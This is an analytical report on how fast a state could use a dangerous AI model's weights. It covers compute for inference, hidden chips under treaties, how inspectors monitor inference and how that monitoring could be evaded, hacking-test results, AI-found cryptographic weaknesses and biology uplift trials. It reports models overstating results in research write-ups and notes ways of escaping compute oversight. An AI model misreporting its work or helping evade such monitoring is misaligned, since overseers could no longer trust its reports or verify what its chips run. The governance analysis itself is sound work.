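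Less harm has been publicly reported so far than one might expect from these numbers. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, relays an argument by Nathan Lambert of Interconnects that nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than five weeks after its weights were released. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open-weight models. The lack of reported attacks is some evidence that attackers need more than a model that doesn't refuse, but five weeks is a short time, and victims often cannot tell which model an attacker used. A government that had used GLM-5.3 for spying would also have kept quiet about it.

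## How many chips does it take to put finished weights to use?

An attacker with a model that refuses nothing still needs chips to run it. Running a model with a trillion weights takes about sixteen Nvidia H100s. Running tens of thousands of copies at once takes roughly as many chips as training the model did. A state that has just trained a model already has those chips, but someone who steals the weights may not.

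### The smallest set-up that works

A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit into the fast memory attached to the chips. A trillion weights at one byte each take up 1,000 gigabytes (GB), and an H100 chip has 80 GB, so the weights alone would fill 12.5 chips. H100s usually come in servers of eight, so the practical minimum is two servers, or 16 chips. Together these have 1,280 GB, which leaves 280 GB for the intermediate results the model stores as it runs.

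Renting 16 chips would cost only $768 a day at the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed for its own costs. Storing each weight in half a byte shrinks the model enough to run on a single server, usually with a small loss of quality.

The chips must read all the weights once to produce each token (a fragment of text). Sixteen H100s can read 1,000 GB in about 19 milliseconds, so the model can write roughly 50 tokens a second per task. One reading can serve many tasks because the chips can apply each weight to all of them once it is loaded. "Copies" of a running model are therefore mostly separate tasks that share one stored set of weights.

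### What the training cluster can run

The number of copies a training cluster can run follows from two rules of thumb. Let N be the number of weights and T the number of tokens in the training data. Processing one token takes about 2N operations, because the chips multiply by each weight once and add up the results. Training also has to work out how to adjust every weight, which takes about 4N more. So:

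- training takes about 6N × T operations
- generating one token takes about 2N operations
- the computing used for training could instead generate 6NT / 2N = 3T tokens.

The model's size, N, cancels out. Suppose a state trains a model on 15 trillion tokens in 90 days. The same cluster could generate 45 trillion tokens in another 90 days, or about 5.8 million a second. At 50 tokens a second per copy, that is enough to run roughly 116,000 copies at once.

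This estimate is too high because, when generating text, chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. If training ran at 20% of the chips' theoretical speed and generation runs at 5–10%, both within the ranges that Epoch AI assumes, the cluster can run 29,000 to 58,000 copies.

For a model that uses all of its trillion weights on every token, the training run takes 9 × 10²⁵ operations. An H100 working at 20% of its theoretical speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so finishing in 90 days takes about 29,000 chips. That works out to one or two copies of the model per chip, a ratio that gives a rough scale for other sites. The table lists their sizes in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one H100.

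| H100-equivalents | Stored sets of weights | Copies at once | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 1 | 16–32 | Two servers |
| 100 | 6 | 100–200 | A shipping container |
| 1,000 | 62 | 1,000–2,000 | A small data centre |
| 10,000 | 625 | 10,000–20,000 | A large data centre |
| 29,000 | About 1,800 | 29,000–58,000 | The training cluster in this example |
| 500,000 | About 31,000 | 500,000–1,000,000 | A hidden project in a 2026 scenario, described below |

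Many recent models use only a small part of their weights for each token. If the trillion-weight model used 50 billion per token, about 1,450 chips could train it in 90 days. In theory those chips could still run 116,000 copies, but that is 80 per chip, and the working notes for so many tasks probably wouldn't fit in memory. The two servers would still have to hold all the weights, but they could run many more copies than the table shows.

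A state that has trained a model in secret can thus run it widely as soon as the model is ready. It doesn't have to buy or move anything, so getting chips adds nothing to U, the time from the completed run to first use. A thief with two servers can run a few dozen copies.

A shortage of chips slows a thief down in a single operation and makes a broad campaign very difficult. A thief running 32 copies would need 12 rounds to make the 367 attempts at a hacking puzzle that Wallace and colleagues estimated for gpt-oss. The training cluster could make 367 attempts at each of 80 or more puzzles in one round.

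The same reasoning applies between states with equally good models. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, says the US has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and argues that this is increasingly an advantage in manpower, since more chips can run more AI workers in the economy and, if necessary, the military. Spare chips are also scarce. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

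### How many chips could a state hide?

If other states respond to a prohibited training run by shutting down the cluster that carried it out, a state can use the weights only if it has chips elsewhere. The most detailed public estimates of how many such chips a state might have are in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to track all AI chips and move them into data centres that both sides can audit.

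*Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026) summarises the group's estimate as 98.5% of existing chips being found and 1.5% staying hidden. The scenario's supplement on covert projects gives a range of 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing, with 80% confidence. The range assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal, that China diverts them competently and the United States searches for them competently, and that the United States never gets unambiguous evidence.

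The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, so these percentages amount to between 200,000 and 2.8 million. The median was about 1.5 million when the scenario came out. According to later discussion by the scenario's team, this median does not allow for the chance that somebody discovers the project, and the branch with a Chinese covert project assumes only about 500,000. Team members also had different intuitions about covert projects, and a lot of uncertainty remained.

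One reader asked why the covert project in that branch takes more than ten years to do what the leading companies were about to do in one. AI Futures Project replied that progress depends heavily on computing, and the project has 500,000 H100-equivalents in a world with 200 million. That may be right about inventing much more advanced AI, but it offers little reassurance about a model that already exists. By the arithmetic above, 500,000 chips could run at least half a million copies of the trillion-weight model. If the state could link the chips efficiently, it could also repeat the 90-day training run in about five days.

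How much the hidden chips matter also depends on how many everyone else has. In the same discussion, the authors argued that a covert project with 100,000 chips would gain little strategic advantage in Plan A, where the monitored data centres keep growing, but might gain a real one if the rest of the world had dismantled its chip industry. The reader who had proposed dismantling it replied that chips mostly break after about five years of use, so a project that couldn't replace them would shrink. That would hamper a decade of secret research, but it would hardly affect a state that wants to use finished weights within a month.

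Current evidence suggests that 1.5% is optimistic, at least without the controls that Plan A assumes. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) starts from Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving on the order of a million, or about 5%, unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster, since most of those chips probably belong to ordinary businesses that nobody has identified.

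Smuggling gives a second indication. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, despite US export controls. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, so if the median is right, more than half were never publicly reported. But export controls are easier to evade than Plan A would be, because under Plan A China would let auditors into its data centres and chip factories.

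Data centres get much harder to find as they get smaller. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling towers or chillers, which look odd on a building of only 2,000 square metres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program for recognising data centres in satellite images that found every test site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 fit into a 12-metre container. These findings assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a state is trying to, Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger size would be difficult to conceal.

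### The 16-chip limit

The strictest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the development of AI much smarter than people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents MIRI's draft treaty, which would ban anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would not affect most hobbyists.

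The limit exists mainly to support the treaty's restrictions on training. Inspectors can only check what chips are doing if they know where the chips are and can reach them, so the draft brings every sizeable group under monitoring and exempts groups too small to matter. Leading developers need thousands of chips for a training run. At the speeds assumed above, 16 H100s would take about five years to complete a run large enough that the draft bans it outright. Scher and colleagues also chose cautious limits because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous.

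Other proposals are looser. Two that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would require owners to have a licence above computing speeds equal to very roughly 100 and 1,000 H100s, with outright bans starting at about 10,000 and 100,000.

The draft does less to restrict inference, because 16 H100s are just enough to hold the trillion-weight model. Someone with stolen weights could stay within the limit and still run a few dozen copies. The limit is even looser in practice because it is set in H100-equivalents, which measure computing speed, while memory determines whether a model fits. Nvidia's H200 computes about as fast as the H100 but has 141 GB of memory, so 16 of them could hold a model with two trillion weights.

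Splitting chips into small groups also slows inference very little, because copies of a finished model can work independently. Spreading chips over many sites slows training more, since chips that train a model together have to keep exchanging large updates. A state with 1,600 hidden chips could put 16 in each of a hundred office buildings and run as many copies as it could from one hall.

Inspectors couldn't find such groups from the air, so enforcing a 16-chip limit depends on tracking chips from the factory. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because so few companies make the chips. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all advanced processors, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Baker and colleagues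 add that whistleblower programmes and records of who has held each chip could still work if a developer spread its training over many small sites. But tracking new chips wouldn't find those that a state hid before the agreement began.

### Can inspectors watch inference?

Telling inference from training looks feasible on chips that inspectors can reach, because chips that generate text send out very little data. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and a very slow connection to the outside. By the estimate above, such a group would run 128–256 copies of the model and send out at most 13,000 tokens, or about 50 kilobytes, a second.

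If the same group helped to train a trillion-weight model, it would normally have to exchange updates of up to 1,000 GB with other groups. Over a connection limited to 10 megabytes a second, a 1,000 GB update would take 28 hours. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could set such limits with small changes to existing equipment, without seeing any of the owner's code. But they warn that advances in distributed training, which needs less communication between sites, could weaken the method.

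Reinforcement learning is harder to stop this way, because clusters that only generate practice answers need only small updates. An update like those for Composer 2, of perhaps three gigabytes, would take five minutes over the slow connection, while a training step can last most of an hour. A monitored data centre could therefore produce practice answers for a hidden cluster that does the training. To prevent this, inspectors would have to restrict incoming data as well, or check that the weights in the data centre never change.

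Even if inspectors can establish that chips are only running a model, they still need to know which model. A prohibited model and a permitted one of similar design would use about the same power and send out about the same amount of text. Inspectors could tell them apart by rerunning a sample of the recorded requests with the declared weights and checking whether the answers match. But the inspectors' machines would then handle the owner's weights and its users' private requests. Scher and Thiergart propose doing this in a data centre that both sides trust, which they call "a tall order".

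Keeping logs is less intrusive. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies record every job with its chip-hours, user, model and purpose, and that independent auditors check the records. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method wouldn't stop a determined cheat, but think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. On a site with 100,000 chips, that is 6,000 chips, enough for at least 6,000 copies of the trillion-weight model. In their example of a company that slows its research, 51% of its computing goes to serving customers, so a dishonest owner could hide illicit inference among a great deal of legitimate inference.

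None of these methods works on chips that inspectors don't know about. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, says the basic way to cheat on rules about AI research is to do the forbidden work on computing that nobody effectively monitors. The problem is worse for inference because a few servers may be enough. Scher and Thiergart say this makes it difficult to monitor every running copy of a model, and they think it more promising to stop the weights from ever leaving one closely watched data centre. That could work against thieves, and for a model whose owner cooperates, but a state that trained its model in secret can copy the weights wherever it likes.

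### Smaller models and cheaper chips

Some dangerous models already fit on far fewer chips than the limit of 16. GLM-5.3 needs 217 GB, which three H100s can hold, so 16 H100s could hold five copies of its weights. The 120-billion-weight version of gpt-oss takes up about 60 GB at half a byte per weight and fits on a single chip. MIRI's draft is meant to stop new advances while people keep using existing AI, so it is not designed to prevent this, but the limit therefore does little to stop misuse of existing models.

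Alexander expects that better chips and algorithms will eventually defeat any agreement that relies on counting chips. Once ordinary academic equipment can train a dangerous model, anyone might be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. This point comes earlier for inference, because running a model takes much less equipment than training it.

Lowering the limit would quickly become impractical. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, while 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, the power draw of a 100-chip site. A three-chip limit would cover single servers in universities and small firms. Before long, it would also have to cover consumer graphics cards, which Koopmanschap and Barten leave out of their analysis.

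Chip limits will probably restrict the newest models for longer. A secretly trained model that surpasses all others is likely to be large, and its owner can get better results by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts. For example, R1-Zero did better in mathematics when the most common of 16 answers was used, but this required 16 times as much generation. A chip shortage limits the user more when the model's abilities depend heavily on this extra generation. The owner can partly work around the shortage by training a smaller model on the large one's answers, as DeepSeek did with R1 and smaller Qwen and Llama models, but the smaller model may lose some of the ability that made the original dangerous.

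## Which dangerous uses are possible almost at once?

A state with a working model and enough chips could start using it the same day for hacking, codebreaking or AI research, because none of these needs a laboratory or a factory. But a first success falls short of a *strategic effect*, meaning one large enough to change what other governments can do, such as a long blackout or access to a rival's military messages. The estimates below start from a working model, so they exclude the one to five weeks of further training and testing.

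| Use | First success | Strategic effect | What mostly sets the pace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spying through computer networks | Hours to days | A few weeks | Reaching the right networks and staying unnoticed |
| Disrupting infrastructure | Days to weeks | One to several months, or days if the state is already inside | Knowledge of the particular equipment |
| Codebreaking | Days, or never | Days after a practical break | Whether a weakness exists |
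| Speeding up AI research | At once | Several months to more than a year | Experiments and the next training run |

The times to a first success rest mainly on tests. The times to a strategic effect are mostly judgment.

### Breaking into a network

The best evidence on hacking comes from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that the UK's AI Security Institute spent five months building with SpecterOps, a security company. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The institute had deliberately left a weak route for models to find in earlier test networks, but not in Zero Energy, according to its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The models started with a connection to the network but no login details, and had to take administrative control of the company's research systems.

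| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Progress had been very quick. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the institute's earlier, weakly defended network, succeeding in only 3 of 10 attempts. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra on 10–13 November, days before OpenAI released it, so a state that had trained such a model in secret could have used this ability before anyone outside knew of it.

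At the median cost, a thousand attempts on networks like this one would cost $168,000. But Zero Energy was easier than a well-run real network in several ways. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists the main ones:

- The network had automated protection, but no security team to notice an intruder and respond.
- The institute had to switch off one Windows security feature because it didn't work well in the simulation.
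- The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- A configuration mistake gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute intended.

Because of the last mistake, the models effectively started with a foothold in the network. The network had no cloud services or real users, which gave the models fewer ways in but less to search. The institute had also switched off the models' safeguards, but a state would do the same with its own model.

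The test may also understate what the models can do. The institute calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). A state's hackers would have better scaffolding, a larger budget and a person steering the model, and Zorz says each of these could improve the results.

### What a real campaign adds

A campaign needs access to its targets, and Zero Energy gave the models some of that access. Real networks, though, are often easier to enter than a hardened test network. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, in most cases by basic means. A state may also have footholds from years of ordinary spying, which it could give to a new model on the first day. In RAND's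 *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, one model built on the progress a different model had made against a target, which saved time and money. RAND warns that this could also make attacks harder to trace.

The attacker also has to choose targets that matter. To cause a blackout, the attacker needs to reach the computers that run the power grid, not just a company's research files, and know how the grid's equipment behaves. A state could study that equipment and build a replica while the model is still in pretraining, but if it starts only when the model is ready, this work could easily take longer than the hacking.

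Large campaigns also require more reliability than a single intrusion. Suppose an attack works only if ten particular targets fail on the same night, and each attempt independently has a 90% chance of success. The chance that all ten succeed is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If the attacker could try twenty targets and needed any ten to fail, success would be almost certain. So an unreliable model is good enough for stealing secrets from whichever ministries it can get into, but much less suited to a precisely timed attack on a few defended sites.

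GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score doesn't establish that it is reliable enough for the second kind. Even on the same network, 12 successes in 12 runs are statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%. Results on other targets vary more. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra on finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. The model solved 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones, 39% of hard ones and none in the "elite" category. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the easy challenges, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones.

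Finally, the attacker may need to stay inside. A spy who wants to read a ministry's email for a year has to avoid its security staff for that long, while someone who wants to shut a system down may need to avoid them for only a few hours. Zero Energy had no defenders, so it provides almost no evidence about persistence. This is the biggest gap in the case for a very short U. RAND also calls for tests with active defenders.

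The estimate of a few weeks for strategic spying assumes that the state has a list of targets and some existing access. It allows for many failed attempts, since only some need to succeed. The estimate for attacks on infrastructure is longer because the state needs time to learn about the equipment and gain access to it. A state that had already done both could probably strike within days.

### The PHP flaws and the attacks that did not come

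On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) reports that security researchers found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), word leaked early and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit the flaws before sites were fixed. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, were among the organisations that temporarily limited access to their sites.

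Five days later, attackers had broken into vulnerable decoy servers set up by a researcher, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). There seems to have been no mass exploitation in the next few weeks either. The AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC described on 24 November used no new weaknesses, which suggests that the PHP flaws were not yet commonly used to break in.

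This is some evidence that even a severe flaw doesn't lead to widespread damage within days. But the people who found the PHP flaws wanted to fix them. A state that found similar flaws with a secret model would tell nobody, so it wouldn't have to act before a fix came out. It would also have little reason to attack millions of websites at once. It could quietly break into a few chosen targets instead, and outsiders might not notice.

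Criminals' use of AI seems to lag some months behind what the best models can do. In early November 2026, British experts had seen a surge in newly discovered flaws but no matching rise in exploitation (Martin 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). It attributed this largely to widely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The timing fits the release of GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August, though this may be a coincidence.

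NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) forecasts AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years. This forecast is about when attacks will happen, so it can be much longer than the estimates above without contradicting them. A state may be able to cripple a rival's power grid long before it has a reason to.

### Codebreaking

Encryption keeps a message secret, and a digital signature proves who sent it. Both depend on mathematical problems that are extremely slow to solve without the right key. Most hackers look for mistakes in the surrounding software instead of attacking the mathematics. An attack on the mathematics can be far more valuable, because it makes every system that uses the same method vulnerable at once.

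Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an improved attack on HAWK, a signature method that was a candidate for a US standard meant to resist quantum computers. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years. Claude Mythos Preview took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing to find, develop and check the attack, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not an expert in this type of cryptography.

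The attack effectively halves HAWK's key strength, so users would need keys twice as long for the same protection. For the smallest version of HAWK, it cuts the expected work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys are still impractical to attack, and nobody had deployed HAWK. Its designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

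Claude also improved the best attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used method for encrypting data with a shared key. The weakened version repeats the scrambling step 7 times instead of 10. The new attack is 200–800 times faster than the old one but still completely impractical. The model at first dismissed an improvement as impossible and made no attempt, so a researcher had to prompt it several times to look for new ideas. A state might likewise own a model that can break a code and not find out until somebody prompts the model persistently enough.

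Claude found the AES attack in a week, but two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. This checking would rarely delay a state that wanted to use an attack. As the cryptographer Matthew Green points out in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), anyone can check a full attack like the one on HAWK by running the code and seeing whether it recovers keys. The results that take a month to check are mostly theoretical improvements, which a spy couldn't use.

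People outside the leading companies can also do this work. In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026) had AI agents generate large numbers of possible attacks and used exact tests to discard the bad ones. They found failures in eight published cryptographic designs, including a voting protocol that no longer protected voters from coercion. The failures were in how the designs used their underlying mathematical problems, not in the problems themselves.

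The most serious findings came on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics. The companies did not name the affected methods or explain how the attacks work. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the newer US standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers, are unaffected.

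It is therefore hard to judge how close anyone is to a practical break. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed and told people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two widely used families of cryptographic methods. But Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the work did not break RSA-2048, a common version of RSA. Two days before the companies' statement, Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. The attacks are most likely real but still too slow or too limited for everyday use. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant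 encryption*, notes that researchers expect them to improve.

Two companies found weaknesses independently, so a third developer with a similarly strong model could probably find some too. The joint statement warns that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. American restrictions would not change this. Soghoian (2026) says in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the US National Security Agency (NSA) has already made the companies stop their AI research on cryptography and has proposed rules for future work. Soghoian thinks stopping such research is unwise and won't work.

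A practical break of encryption could have a strategic effect faster than any other use in this section. According to the NSA advisory that Tsai quotes, adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. A state with such an archive could start reading years of a rival's correspondence as soon as the attack worked. It would not have to break into anything, and the rival would see nothing unusual. Switching to new encryption protects only later messages, and even Anthropic and OpenAI, which know what the weaknesses are, expect their own switch to continue into the first half of 2027. A broken signature method is slower to exploit, because the attacker still has to get a forged message or software update to the victim.

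No amount of computing guarantees that a code can be broken, however. Hackers can usually move on to another target, but a codebreaker's rival may use a method with no useful weakness. A government planning for the worst should assume that U for codebreaking is measured in days, while accepting that the code may never be broken.

### Speeding up AI research

A model that helps build its successor can shorten every later step. It can write practice problems for post-training, repair scaffolding and look for ways to train with less computing power. If other states still take as long to respond, a warning that came early enough for the first model may come too late for the next.

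How much time this saves depends on which steps the model speeds up. In an invented example, a new model needs 40 days of research and engineering followed by 60 days of pretraining. If AI makes the research *s* times faster and better methods make pretraining *e* times faster, the total is 40/*s* + 60/*e* days. Doubling the speed of research alone reduces the total from 100 days to 80, and even instant research would leave the 60 days of pretraining. If AI doubles the speed of research and also finds a method that makes pretraining 1.5 times faster, the total falls to 60 days. If every new model brought the same two speedups again, the next two would take about 37 and 23 days.

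The evidence so far is much stronger for faster engineering than for better methods. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

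These percentages don't translate directly into faster research. If agents complete 46% of ten tasks that would each take a person three hours, they save 13.8 of the 30 hours of human work. But if a person needs half an hour to check each of the ten results, the net saving falls to 8.8 hours, which makes this part of the work about 1.4 times as fast. Researchers also choose which tasks to give the agents, and presumably avoid those that seem hopeless.

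Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a better training method themselves. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), it asked two models to match a recent human-devised method they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models also overstated their results in their write-ups, which would mislead a project that relied on those write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had originally worked on those questions rejected both results.

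The OpenAI and Epoch AI findings are compatible, because carrying out a well-defined task that takes a few hours is easier than having a good new idea. Together they suggest that current models can raise *s* noticeably but *e* only a little. OpenAI does not expect an automated AI researcher soon. *Research acceleration*, a separate report it published in September 2026, two months before its figures on research tasks, gives March 2028 as its target. A secret project with similar models would probably need several months to gain much from them, and perhaps more than a year to open a lead that others couldn't close.

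A state that is behind may benefit from its models sooner than one that is ahead, because it can copy methods that others have published or its hackers have stolen. Its models then mainly have to do engineering, which they already do fairly well. Epoch AI's result is therefore less reassuring about a state that is catching up than about one trying to pull ahead.

AI agents could also make a secret project harder to find. Whistleblowing and staff interviews, two ways to detect a prohibited training run, depend on people who know about it. If agents can watch the run at night and fix most of what breaks, the project needs fewer such people, and other states may take longer to discover it.

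## Which dangerous uses still need laboratories, factories or armed forces?

Biological weapons and greater military power depend on work that a model cannot do from inside a data centre, such as growing organisms, building machines or retraining soldiers. For most of these uses, U is probably between months and many years, while a state could start hacking with a new model on the day it was ready. People disagree about how much AI can shorten the physical work, and the evidence is better for biology than for armies.

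### Skill that instructions leave out

Laboratory work depends on *tacit knowledge*, skill that people learn by practice and find hard to put into words. An experienced biologist may see at a glance that a batch of cells is unhealthy without being able to explain exactly how they can tell. A newcomer can follow every line of the written instructions and still end up with dead cells.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money, its own laboratories and members with scientific training. It attempted several biological attacks in the first half of the 1990s, but none is known to have killed anyone, and in at least one the material it released was harmless. The cult used a chemical weapon in its March 1995 attack on the Tokyo underground, which killed more than a dozen people.

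The Soviet Union built biological weapons through a secret programme that grew rapidly in the early 1970s, employed tens of thousands of people and lasted into the early 1990s. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley interviewed former Soviet weapons scientists for *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) and found that moving production of an existing weapon to a new plant took years, even though the new team had written instructions and help from experienced colleagues. Soviet scientists also spent well over a decade trying to create altered organisms, but few of these seem to have become finished weapons.

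AI models are good at supplying written knowledge, which the Soviet teams already had. But a model can also answer questions during the work and look at a photograph of a failed experiment, which is closer to what an experienced colleague does. Some of Aum's mistakes were factual errors that a good adviser might have caught.

Some biologists think people rely too much on this barrier. Jia, Bostock and Mak, who work at SecureBio, the organisation that tested gpt-oss for OpenAI, argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the simplest way to misuse biology requires only basic laboratory skills. If they are right, the obstacle is even smaller for a state, which can hire people who already have those skills.

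### Trials of AI help in biology

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). Researchers did not know whether a beginner could turn such answers into laboratory results. They have since run trials in which some participants used AI models and others had only the internet.

Two of these trials took place entirely on paper or computers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes one with beginners. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, and 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds did longer tasks that required programming. Anthropic ran the other trial with trained biologists and published the results in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview.

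The other two trials took place in laboratories. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, in which employees with no laboratory experience tried a routine task with bacteria. The non-profit Active Site ran a much larger trial, which Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

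| Trial | Participants | Work | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *LLM Novice Uplift* | 57 beginners | Written and computer-based | 4.16 times as accurate with AI |
| Anthropic | 33 biologists with PhD-level training | Written plans | Average score 0.64 with AI, 0.37 without |
| Los Alamos pilot | 10 beginners | Laboratory | No significant difference |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 beginners | Laboratory, 8 weeks | 5.2% finished the core tasks with AI, 6.6% without |

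In the written trial, beginners with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. But they did worse than the models did alone, so they weren't getting everything the models could offer. In Anthropic's trial, even the best plans had flaws that would have stopped them from fully working.

Most participants in Active Site's trial were undergraduates. They had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks that stand in for part of the work of producing a virus. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks or told them which materials to use. The AI group could use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions.

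Only four of the 77 people with AI and five of the 76 without it finished the three core tasks. In one of these, keeping cells alive, 69% of the AI group and 55% of the others succeeded, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on that task. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because many of the skills are easier to copy from a video than from text.

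The trial can't rule out a moderate benefit, because so few people finished. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. Hong and colleagues pooled results from all the tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. The mid-2025 models therefore seem unlikely to have a large effect on beginners.

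Before the trial, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. According to Hong and colleagues, the forecast was that 27% of beginners would finish with AI and 12% without it. Almost everyone surveyed expected AI to help more than it did, and the forecasts also overestimated how well beginners would do without it.

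The trial was in some ways easier than the work a secret group would face. Active Site provided a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, and participants never had to combine the separate tasks into one project. The trial was harder in other ways, because participants could not ask an experienced person for help or study the tasks at home. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* concludes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate the effect of AI outside them.

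### What newer models may have changed

Some of the beginners failed because the models gave them bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (SecureBio and RAND, November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the chat records and notebooks from Active Site's trial. They looked at one task that began with planning on a computer, where participants had to choose the right materials and the right way to combine them.

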